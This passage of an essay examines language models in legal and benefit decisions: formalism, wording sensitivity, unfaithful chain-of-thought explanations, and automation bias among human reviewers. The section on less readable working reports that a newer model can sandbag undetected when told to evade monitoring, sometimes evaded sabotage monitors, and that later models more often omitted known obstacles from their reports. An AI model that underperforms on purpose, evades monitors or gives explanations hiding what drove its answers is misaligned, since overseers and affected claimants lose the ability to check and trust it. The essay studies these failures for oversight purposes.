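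The keywords are weaker evidence. For reliable outlets the models listed terms such as "local news" and "evidence-based", and for unreliable ones "misinformation", "conspiracy" and the names of politicians. Keywords that only summarised a page's content were similar for both groups, which suggests that the outlets covered much the same topics in different ways. The lists show that the models consistently associate certain words with certain labels, but not that the words produced the labels, because a model may have chosen keywords to fit a label it was going to give anyway. An experimenter could test this by changing a homepage's vocabulary but not its facts. In their abstract, Loru and colleagues write that models "may rely" on lexical associations, but in their conclusion they treat it as established.

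In a comparison covering 27 Italian-language outlets, 50 lay participants and a set of software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps to judge reliability. Each chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The agents identified all the unreliable outlets, but they also rejected 77 per cent of those that the participants thought reliable. The participants' verdicts matched NewsGuard's about as often as random guesses would.

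Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which participants rarely chose, while participants gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The agents' criteria were therefore closer to those of professional fact-checkers than the lay participants' were. Loru and colleagues nevertheless explain the shared first choice differently for each group, writing that the participants' emphasis on accuracy "likely reflects deliberative reasoning" and that the agents' comes from patterns learned in training. They did not measure deliberation, and the participants, who did no better than chance, would presumably have done better if they had deliberated successfully about accuracy. The experiment therefore supports only part of the theory of epistemia that Quattrociocchi, a co-author, draws from it. Models can produce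 a plausible rating without examining the outlet, but the experiment does not show that the people examined it any better.

### Sympathy and precedent

In law, experienced professionals disagree about how closely to follow a rule, so it is less clear whose answers a model should match. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task is a simulated appeal based on a war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the file vary whether the defendant appears sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent. Comparing decisions across the versions shows how much each factor changes the result.

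Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not. Judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken the same test behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge, including by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call such a decision-maker a formalist, meaning one who decides by the legal rules alone.

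Claude wrote that second article from the paper, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it, adding a few comments in brackets. The article claims that the formalism is "deeply embedded" in GPT-4o's architecture, but a series of failed prompts cannot establish this. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner offered a different explanation. He said that developers train models on the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. If sympathy influences judges but they don't mention it in their opinions, a model trained on those opinions will learn to decide cases without it.

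Posner and Saran think the judges did better than the model. They argue, in a passage quoted in an article on the experiment by Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, that GPT-4o decided much as students do, so anyone who thinks professionals are better judges than students must conclude that professionals are also better than the model. This assumes that responding to sympathy is part of what makes professionals better. They could be better at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be worse than students at ignoring a defendant's charm. The evidence from the judges is also thin, since 31 judges spread evenly over four versions would leave about eight for each.

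Norton's account of her own work fits neither side of the comparison. She says that if the law compels a result that will create a bad precedent, she will reluctantly reach it. But she may rule from the bench instead of writing an opinion, add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers beforehand that they may regret not settling. An experiment that records only the outcome of an appeal would miss all of this, as would a model that only proposed outcomes.

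Other models have shown the same formalism as GPT-4o. Posner's lecture also covered an experiment on choice of law, the question of which state's law governs a dispute that touches several states. Participants decided this for a claim arising from a car accident, some under a fixed rule and others under a more flexible standard. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time. Part of this difference depends on the experiment's definition of error, which included any departure from the law. A judge who departs from the obvious reading of a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows.

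A formalist model might treat the woman in the benefit case well or badly, but it would not refuse her because she had sounded rude on the telephone. Her agency's rules do not define "good reason", however, so even a formalist model would have to decide what they require. The two experiments give little evidence of how a model would do this, because in both, the researchers could identify an answer that followed the law.

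*JusticeAxis* (2026), a set of test cases, treats good adjudication as lying between rigid application of rules and discretion without legal grounds. It scores each model's judgment against three reference answers by lawyers. Models of different sizes failed in different ways. An accompanying system, which gives a model a graph of legal elements and verified experience, closed part of the gap. The scores measure agreement with particular lawyers, which may be the best measure available for open legal standards.

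### Whose answers a model should match

Some legal standards refer to what ordinary people think, and for these, agreement with lay people may be the right target for a model. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, compared models with lay people on negligence, consent and hidden fees, and found that some models reproduced the human patterns. In negligence cases, for example, the judgements of both depended more on social norms than on whether a precaution was worth its cost, although textbooks emphasise the cost. This similarity is more informative than a matching verdict because it shows that the model responds to the same features of a case as people do. The process inside the model could still be very different.

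*Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) argues that courts can use such results. Under its proposal, the majority views a model has absorbed can help a court interpret an open standard, provided that the court scrutinises them carefully. Lawyers usually regard a model's social biases as a defect. A tribunal could ask a model whether most people would expect a daughter to telephone the agency from the ambulance. The answer would be evidence about public expectations, and the tribunal would still decide the case.

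It is hard to know which public the model represents. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* reports earlier findings that models' moral ratings correlate well with those of English-speaking participants and less well with those of people around the world. For a claimant from a community with stronger expectations about caring for parents, the "majority" might not include her neighbours. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen also dispute the claim that consulting a model makes judging more objective. The judge still has to make discretionary choices, which fits Coan and Surden's "law of conservation of judgment".

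### Changes of wording and model

Some American lawyers have already asked models questions that call for judgement. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this in a separate opinion, and the answer did not determine the outcome of the case. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given Claude entire case files and asked it to write the opinions.

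Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that these experiments face two gaps. One is a reliability gap, because nobody has shown that the method gives stable results. They rechecked the proponents' examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input could change the output greatly, often by enough to alter the outcome of a case. They compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

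Even if the results were stable, a model's predictions of text would be evidence of what a policy means only if they matched how the relevant speakers use the words. Critics of this method point out that surveying a huge number of breakfast-cereal buyers would give a precise but useless estimate of the sun's temperature. Work like Arbel's comparison with lay people could help test for that match on some questions. Unikowsky's approach does not, because he relies on how persuasive the opinions are, and a persuasive opinion can support either side.

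The reliability gap has several sources, and chance is the easiest to deal with. If a model proposes refusal with probability *p* each time it processes the woman's file, two officers who each run it once will receive different proposals with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 42 per cent when *p* is 0.7. Running the file a hundred times would estimate *p* well, but only for that model and that wording of the instruction. A slightly different wording might lower *p* to 0.3.

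A trivial change of wording can reverse a language model's advice on a moral dilemma. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to models from the GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would bring about the better result, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. This is a stronger form of omission bias, the common human tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. In a second study, most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the wording of a question could reverse their advice. The researchers trace both biases to the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, so a developer might be able to remove them.

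A benefit agency would have to watch for the same bias. A model that leans towards "no" will tend to help the claimant if asked "Should the agency refuse this claim?" and to harm her if asked "Should the agency allow this claim?"

Human officers are inconsistent too, so instability alone does not make models worse. Grimmelman and colleagues accept that human interpretation varies in reliability, but they think a model does something different in kind, because a legitimate legal opinion is reached by reasoning from the sources to a conclusion. A slanted instruction to a model also affects every claim at once, which no single strict officer can do.

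### Tasks with an answer to check

Models look better on some tasks with a known answer. *Contract MadLibs* describes an experiment in which Hoffman and his colleagues hid terms in contracts and asked models to work out what the parties had written. The models did better than human lawyers at using the rest of the contract to tell when a deal departed from the norm. On 119 commercial contracts from 2025 and 2026 company filings, overall accuracy was 87 per cent. It was at least 95 per cent for promissory notes and credit agreements, which mostly follow templates, but only 61 per cent for indemnification clauses, which parties negotiate individually. Because the contracts are recent, the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

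All six models missed the same five contracts, and in each of these the parties had reversed the usual term. If each model had erred independently on 13 per cent of contracts, the chance of all six missing a given contract would have been 0.13⁶, or about one in 200,000, and this would almost certainly not have happened with any of the 119. Errors are never fully independent, since some contracts are harder for everyone, but six models that agree should still not count as six separate opinions. A benefit agency that asked several models about a claim would learn least from their agreement when the claimant's circumstances were unusual.

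Giving a model the correct answer also does not ensure that it marks well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) entered several models for the written examination for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about public contracts. The examining committee gave GPT-4.1's paper 37 points out of 100. GPT-4o gave the same paper 88, although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had listed, and it hardly distinguished the better papers from a much worse one by Bielik, a Polish model. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may mark more strictly. But the result is a warning to any agency that plans to have one model check another's refusals, because the checking model could report high quality where the officers' own reading would not.

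Forecasting gives the cleanest test, because forecasts can be scored against what happens, without a marker having to assess the reasoning. It also requires judgement in the sense of weighing details that no rule settles. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, a common scoring method awards ln *p* points if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. A confident tone does not affect the score. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, their expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

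In 2026 an AI system won one of the Metaculus Cups, seasonal tournaments on a website where people forecast public events. One season's ranking depends partly on luck and on who else entered. Still, the win is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine's answers to open questions are only plausible, since plausible prose would not have improved its ranking. The result is less useful to the benefit office, because a forecasting question specifies in advance what will count as an answer, while the parties to the woman's claim disagree about what makes a reason good. A good forecaster could estimate how likely a tribunal is to allow her appeal, but the agency would still have to decide whether it ought to pay her.

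### The case for using models in federal rulemaking

When US federal agencies write regulations, they publish drafts and must respond to significant public comments, sometimes thousands for a single rule. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, makes a qualified case for using language models in this work. Ascher compares a model to a diligent junior employee who can summarise literature, explain competing views, draft prose and sort comments, but whose work a manager has to review.

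The comparison leads to a practical rule that agencies should not use a model's output when checking it would take about as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a draft regulation is consistent with one court case, but checking it against all relevant precedent is much harder. Ascher also proposes that an agency should generate only as much text as its staff can review, and that reviewers should see the prompts so that they can notice when a colleague has led the model towards a preferred conclusion. Under these rules, the benefit office could use a model to find the note of the woman's telephone call, because an officer can confirm it in seconds. It could use the model to assess her reason only if an officer had time to weigh it too.

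Ascher's argument rests on a lawyer's general assessment of what models do well, not on a trial in an agency. Ascher also reports that a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally declined to argue for objectively wrong legal positions when instructed to be candid. This may be an improvement on the models that Coan and Surden tested in 2024, which reversed themselves whenever they saw counterarguments. However, Ascher's test was informal, and the legal questions in Coan and Surden's test had no objectively wrong side.

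Ascher also suggests asking a model the same question several times, with small variations, and placing more confidence in answers that stay the same. This would expose the effects of chance and wording that Grimmelman and colleagues describe, but not mistakes that a model makes every time, like those on the five contracts in Hoffman's experiment. To find those, an agency needs cases whose answers it already trusts. Ascher proposes running models on the comments from past rulemakings and comparing the summaries with the agency's own analysis.

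A benefit agency could run a similar test on old claims that went to a tribunal, counting how often the model proposed the tribunal's outcome. The tribunal's rulings would be a better standard than the officers' decisions, since the tribunal has the authority to say what "good reason" means. But they would cover only the claimants who appealed, and people who give up after a first refusal may have had different reasons for missing their appointments.

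## Whether a model's written reasons are the reasons for its answer

A model could match the tribunal's decision on every old claim and still give reasons that played no part in its answers. Suppose the refusal letter's only reason is that the woman did not telephone before the appointment, and she proves that her telephone was at home. If the missed call led the model to propose refusal, giving it this fact should change the proposal. If the model proposed refusal because her doctor's letter was short, she has used her appeal to contest a point that did not affect the proposal, without being told the real reason.

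### Causing an answer and adopting a reason

A reason causes an answer if the answer would have been different without it. An official adopts a reason by accepting it as the ground for the outcome, and must then defend it, apply it in similar cases and reconsider the outcome if the reason proves false. An officer might read the generated letter, check the file, agree that a claimant with a telephone should have called, and sign. The telephone may not have affected the model's proposal, but it is now part of the officer's reason, and a tribunal can question the officer about it. Stated reasons can therefore support accountability if they report what caused the outcome, or if a person has adopted them and can defend them. A letter meets neither condition if a model wrote it to fit an outcome that was already fixed and an officer signed it without reading it.

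Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. In its example, a model chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate man of 54 and a woman of 26 with excellent problem-solving skills, and favours the woman by 74 per cent to 26 per cent. If her sex influenced the choice but the explanation cited only her problem-solving skills, the explanation would be incomplete. If those skills made no difference, it would also be unsound.

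### The hint test

Nobody can simply read a model's reasons off its internal calculations, so researchers change something in the request and see whether the explanation reflects the change. The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
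3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

If the model switches answers 200 times and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, its faithfulness rate is 25 per cent. The third step is the evidence that the hint mattered, although a model that gave both answers nearly equal probability might have switched by chance.

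The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin and colleagues. Some prompts contained a suggested answer, and others contained worked examples whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models followed these hints and produced explanations that did not mention them. Turpin and colleagues also used questions about social stereotypes. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the explanations for those questions often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the feature that had produced it.

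Those models came before "reasoning models", which developers train to generate long working, or a "chain of thought". *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Workings that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an official should not take length as a sign that the working discloses what influenced the answer.

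Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models with published parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models switched to the answer in a written hint 10,276 times, and their workings included an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate was 79.4 per cent when the hint was a leaked answer key, but only 35.5 per cent when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A previous refusal in a benefit file is much like the second kind of hint.

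These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Changing the procedure that classified the workings raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3 to 98.9. An agency can't apply a figure from such a study to its own letters.

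A claimant would normally see the letter but not the model's working. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched models' working and visible answers for words connected with the hint. In 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint, the words appeared in the working but not in the visible answer. In 0.5 per cent, they appeared only in the visible answer. The prompts told the models to select an answer, not to explain it, so some visible answers may have left out the hint because they were short. Still, an agency that kept only the letters would lose most of the evidence about what had influenced them.

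### Rationalisation without planted hints

Real files seldom contain misleading hints like a false remark from a Stanford professor, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted none in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the same question with the films swapped. Answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction. The set had 4,834 pairs, and each model answered every question ten times.

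In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it again answered no, but this time it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents and left out the hemispheres. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Either explanation might look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

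Arcuschin and his co-authors counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 per cent of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended working on 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. This last figure is compatible with Anthropic's 25 per cent for the same model because Arcuschin's rate is a share of all pairs, while Anthropic's is a share of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

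The wording of a question might also have changed which facts a model recalled, which would look like rationalisation but not be it. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not established which way the causality runs. But in a median of 18 per cent of the unfaithful pairs, the models changed their arguments without changing their facts, and measurements inside the models partly detected a lean towards one answer before the models began their reasoning.

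The best models' low rates of rationalisation are encouraging, but they come from questions with a correct answer. Arcuschin and his co-authors warn that rationalisation is harder to detect where several arguments may be valid. If a model argued in one letter that a call the next morning was prompt, and in another that it was too late, a reader could not look up the correct answer to see which argument to distrust.

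In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran a test closer to a refusal letter. Models chose among several candidate answers, each with a short profile, and named a fact missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added that fact to the profile and asked again. In 387 cases from three small open models, this switched the choice to the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57). The effect did not clearly reappear in three other models. In another run, an irrelevant sentence also changed the choice more often when it was added to the profile the model had criticised than when it was added elsewhere. Supplying the missing fact therefore sometimes affects the choice, but drawing attention to the criticised profile also has an effect.

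Rastogi also found that in about 32 per cent of the rejections that cited a specific missing fact, the fact was in the profile. The benefit office would make the same mistake if it told the woman that she had given no explanation when the note of her call was in the file. An officer could catch that error in a minute without knowing how the model works.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model performs a very large number of calculations to reach an answer, so any short explanation has to leave most of them out. They first reproduced the usual result, finding that three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. They then examined the same models in other ways.

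One approach was to generate many explanations for each question. If *c* out of *n* explanations mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly drawn explanations does so is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor hint and 16 draws, this chance was close to 0.9 for one model but below 0.5 for the other two. With hints in the question's metadata or formatting, extra draws hardly raised it for these models. The result supports the objection for the professor hint, but the original criticism still largely holds for the others.

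Their other evidence is stronger. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) now be the probability of the hinted answer given question *x* and working *c*. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint added, and *c*ₕ the working that the model generates for *x*ₕ. The direct effect of the hint is *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*), which keeps the old working. The indirect effect is *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*), which keeps the old question and replaces only the working. For the professor hint, the average indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three models, even though the workings never mentioned the professor. The hint had changed the working, which in turn had changed the answer.

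This fits an earlier caution in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer had stopped changing, the remaining sentences were probably reasons written after the answer was fixed. But the researchers note that such reasons can still be faithful, and that reasons written before an answer need not have caused it.

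The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasons matters less to the claimant than to researchers, because she receives only one letter. If a previous refusal in her file changed the answer but the letter mentions only the telephone, she cannot contest that earlier refusal, even if the telephone also affected the answer.

Explanations can still be useful when they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer, in this case another model, predict the first model's answers to similar questions. The explanations helped for every model that produced them, and those from the best model corrected about a third of the observer's wrong predictions. With these, an observer that had been right 70 times out of 100 would be right about 80 times. A welfare adviser who reads many of the agency's letters might also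 learn something true about how the agency's model treats missed appointments.

### Less readable working in newer models

Faithfulness has not improved steadily with each generation of models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less "monitorable" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer was less able to identify aspects of its behaviour, such as whether it would cause harm. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. It also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent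 text, and reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

An agency that wanted to know why its model proposed refusing a benefit would depend on the same written working that is used to check for sabotage. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) gives reasons to expect monitorability to decline further. Better initial training and some design changes let models solve more problems without any written working, and later training can give them more control over what they write. The OpenAI researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written working. A model that can decide a benefit claim without written working has less need to write down the reasons for its decision.

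*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. In a benefit office, such an obstacle might be a page of a doctor's letter that the model could not read.

### People also misreport their reasons

Psychologists ran something like the hint test on people decades earlier. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people often infer their reasons from common ideas about why people choose things, instead of observing the cause in themselves.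 A model trained on human writing could easily learn those ideas too.

In experiments on "choice blindness", people defend choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, and some cited features that only the substituted face had. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of participants' answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of two altered statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.

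This second experiment suggests that an officer who sees "refuse" on the screen above their own name may defend the refusal sincerely and well without ever having chosen it. A tribunal would learn more from notes the officer made before seeing the proposal, or from asking what fact would have led the officer to allow the claim, than from this defence.

### What an organisation could supply in the model's place

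People, like models, can give false reasons for their decisions without realising it. This does not excuse the fault in models, because holding people accountable has never depended on their knowing why they decided as they did. A tribunal can question an official, hold them to what they said and recommend or impose consequences. An agency that uses a model has to provide these checks some other way.

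Questioning is the easiest to replace. The agency can run the same file again without the sentence about the telephone, or with a longer letter from the doctor, and see whether the proposal changes. In this respect it could do better than before, because an officer can't judge a case again without remembering the first time. Each version of the file needs many runs, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model's answers can vary between identical runs. If the model proposed refusal in 70 runs out of 100 with the telephone and 69 without it, the telephone was not the reason. The test requires the original file, instructions and version of the model, but the agency may not have kept them, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Someone at the agency would still have to explain to the tribunal why it relied on the proposal.

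Holding a model to its reasons takes more work than holding a person to theirs. An officer who refuses one claimant because she had a telephone will find it awkward to refuse the next because he had none and should have borrowed one. Even a mistaken reason can affect a person's later choices. In a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, participants who had accepted a photograph switched for the one they chose tended to prefer the new face when they chose again. Generating a letter does not change a model's parameters, so the reason in it has no effect on the next claim unless the agency's software carries it over. The agency could keep a register of reasons, include the relevant ones in each request and search new letters for contradictions. This would make the generated reasons policy, so someone with authority should first decide whether they are good policy.

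The agency cannot pass sanctions on to the model, so it has to bear them itself by paying compensation, reopening similar refusals or disciplining whoever approved the system. By Davies's law, these sanctions help only if the people who bear them can also change the instructions or the time allowed for each file. Courts have separate rules on whether an agency may defend a refusal with reasons it adopted afterwards.

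Even an agency that did all this could adopt honest reasons for every refusal and miss what was causing the refusals. Suppose its model proposes refusal for 30 per cent of claimants who write in poor English and for 20 per cent of others with equally good excuses. Each letter might cite a call the claimant failed to make, and a careful officer might agree with every one. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in law can look principled while concealing a bias. No single appeal would reveal the bias in this example. To find it, the agency would have to compare refusal rates between the two groups, or correct the English in a sample of files and run them through the model again.

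## Experiments on people who review a model's advice

An agency can defend using a model that may be biased or mistaken by saying that an officer checks every proposal before it takes effect. It hopes this review will catch the model's errors and keep the decision the officer's own. But when an officer agrees with the model, the record doesn't show whether the officer opened the file.

Researchers who study such reviews worry most about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. An officer would make an error of commission by approving a letter that says the woman gave no explanation when the note of her call is in the file.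 If the agency had sent her appointment letter to an old address and the model's summary omitted this, an officer who missed it would make an error of omission. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of overriding correct advice.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Agencies can easily count how often officers agree with a model, but this count is a poor measure of how well they review its advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes the wrong outcome in 80 of 1,000 files and that three reviewers each change 30 files. All three agree with the model 97 per cent of the time. Reviewer A corrects 20 errors but spoils 10 right answers, leaving 70 errors. Reviewer B corrects 30 errors, leaving 50. Reviewer C spoils 30 right answers, leaving 110 errors.

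If a reviewer of *N* files corrects *c* of the model's *E* errors and spoils *s* right answers, *E* − *c* + *s* errors remain. The agreement rate is 1 − (*c* + *s*)/*N*, which depends on how many files the reviewer changed and not on which ones. The share of errors corrected and the share of right answers spoiled are more useful. Reviewer A corrected 25 per cent of the errors and spoiled about 1 per cent of the right answers, while B corrected 37.5 per cent and spoiled none. Calculating these shares requires knowing which files the model got wrong. An agency usually does not know this, but experimenters do, because they can plant the errors themselves.

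### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants each tried to solve seven short problems that had tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

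Most participants could consult ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the problems, while those with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. People with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 77 out of 100, against 65 for those working alone.

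The 79.8 per cent overstates the harm done by the assistant's wrong answers. These were the answers that people tend to reach unaided, and the group without the assistant got more than half of the problems wrong, so many participants who followed a wrong answer would have given it anyway. The fall of 14 percentage points, from 45.8 to 31.5, is a better measure of the harm. Participants with the assistant did slightly better overall than those without it, averaging about 51 per cent across the two kinds of problem, although about half of its answers were wrong.

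Shaw and Nave infer from the answers that people had stopped thinking, but someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would have given the same answers. The participants were also solving problems with optional help, whereas the benefit officer sees a proposed outcome on every file and has to decide whether to change it.

### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half received the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers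 inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since both groups received sound advice on three of the cases, the difference on the other three was presumably about twice as large.

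The comparison group also had advice, so the 14 points measure the gap between good and bad advice. A KAUST seminar announcement, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), mistakenly describes this gap as a drop relative to unassisted physicians. The harm of bad advice compared with none could be much smaller. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, only about a third of the equivalent gap was a drop below what people achieved alone. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it did not make physicians immune to bad advice.

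### The same decisions as advice and as review

Advice from a model can also improve professional decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout model that cites passages it finds in medical guidelines and a textbook. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own.

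The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time. When the physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3 per cent of the time. But they did not simply defer to it, since they kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong.

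The result looks worse if we treat the physicians as reviewers of CORA. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, while the physicians' final answers were wrong in 128. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 where it was right (92 − 31 + 67 = 128). Although CORA made the physicians more accurate, accepting all of its answers would have led to 36 fewer errors on these questions.

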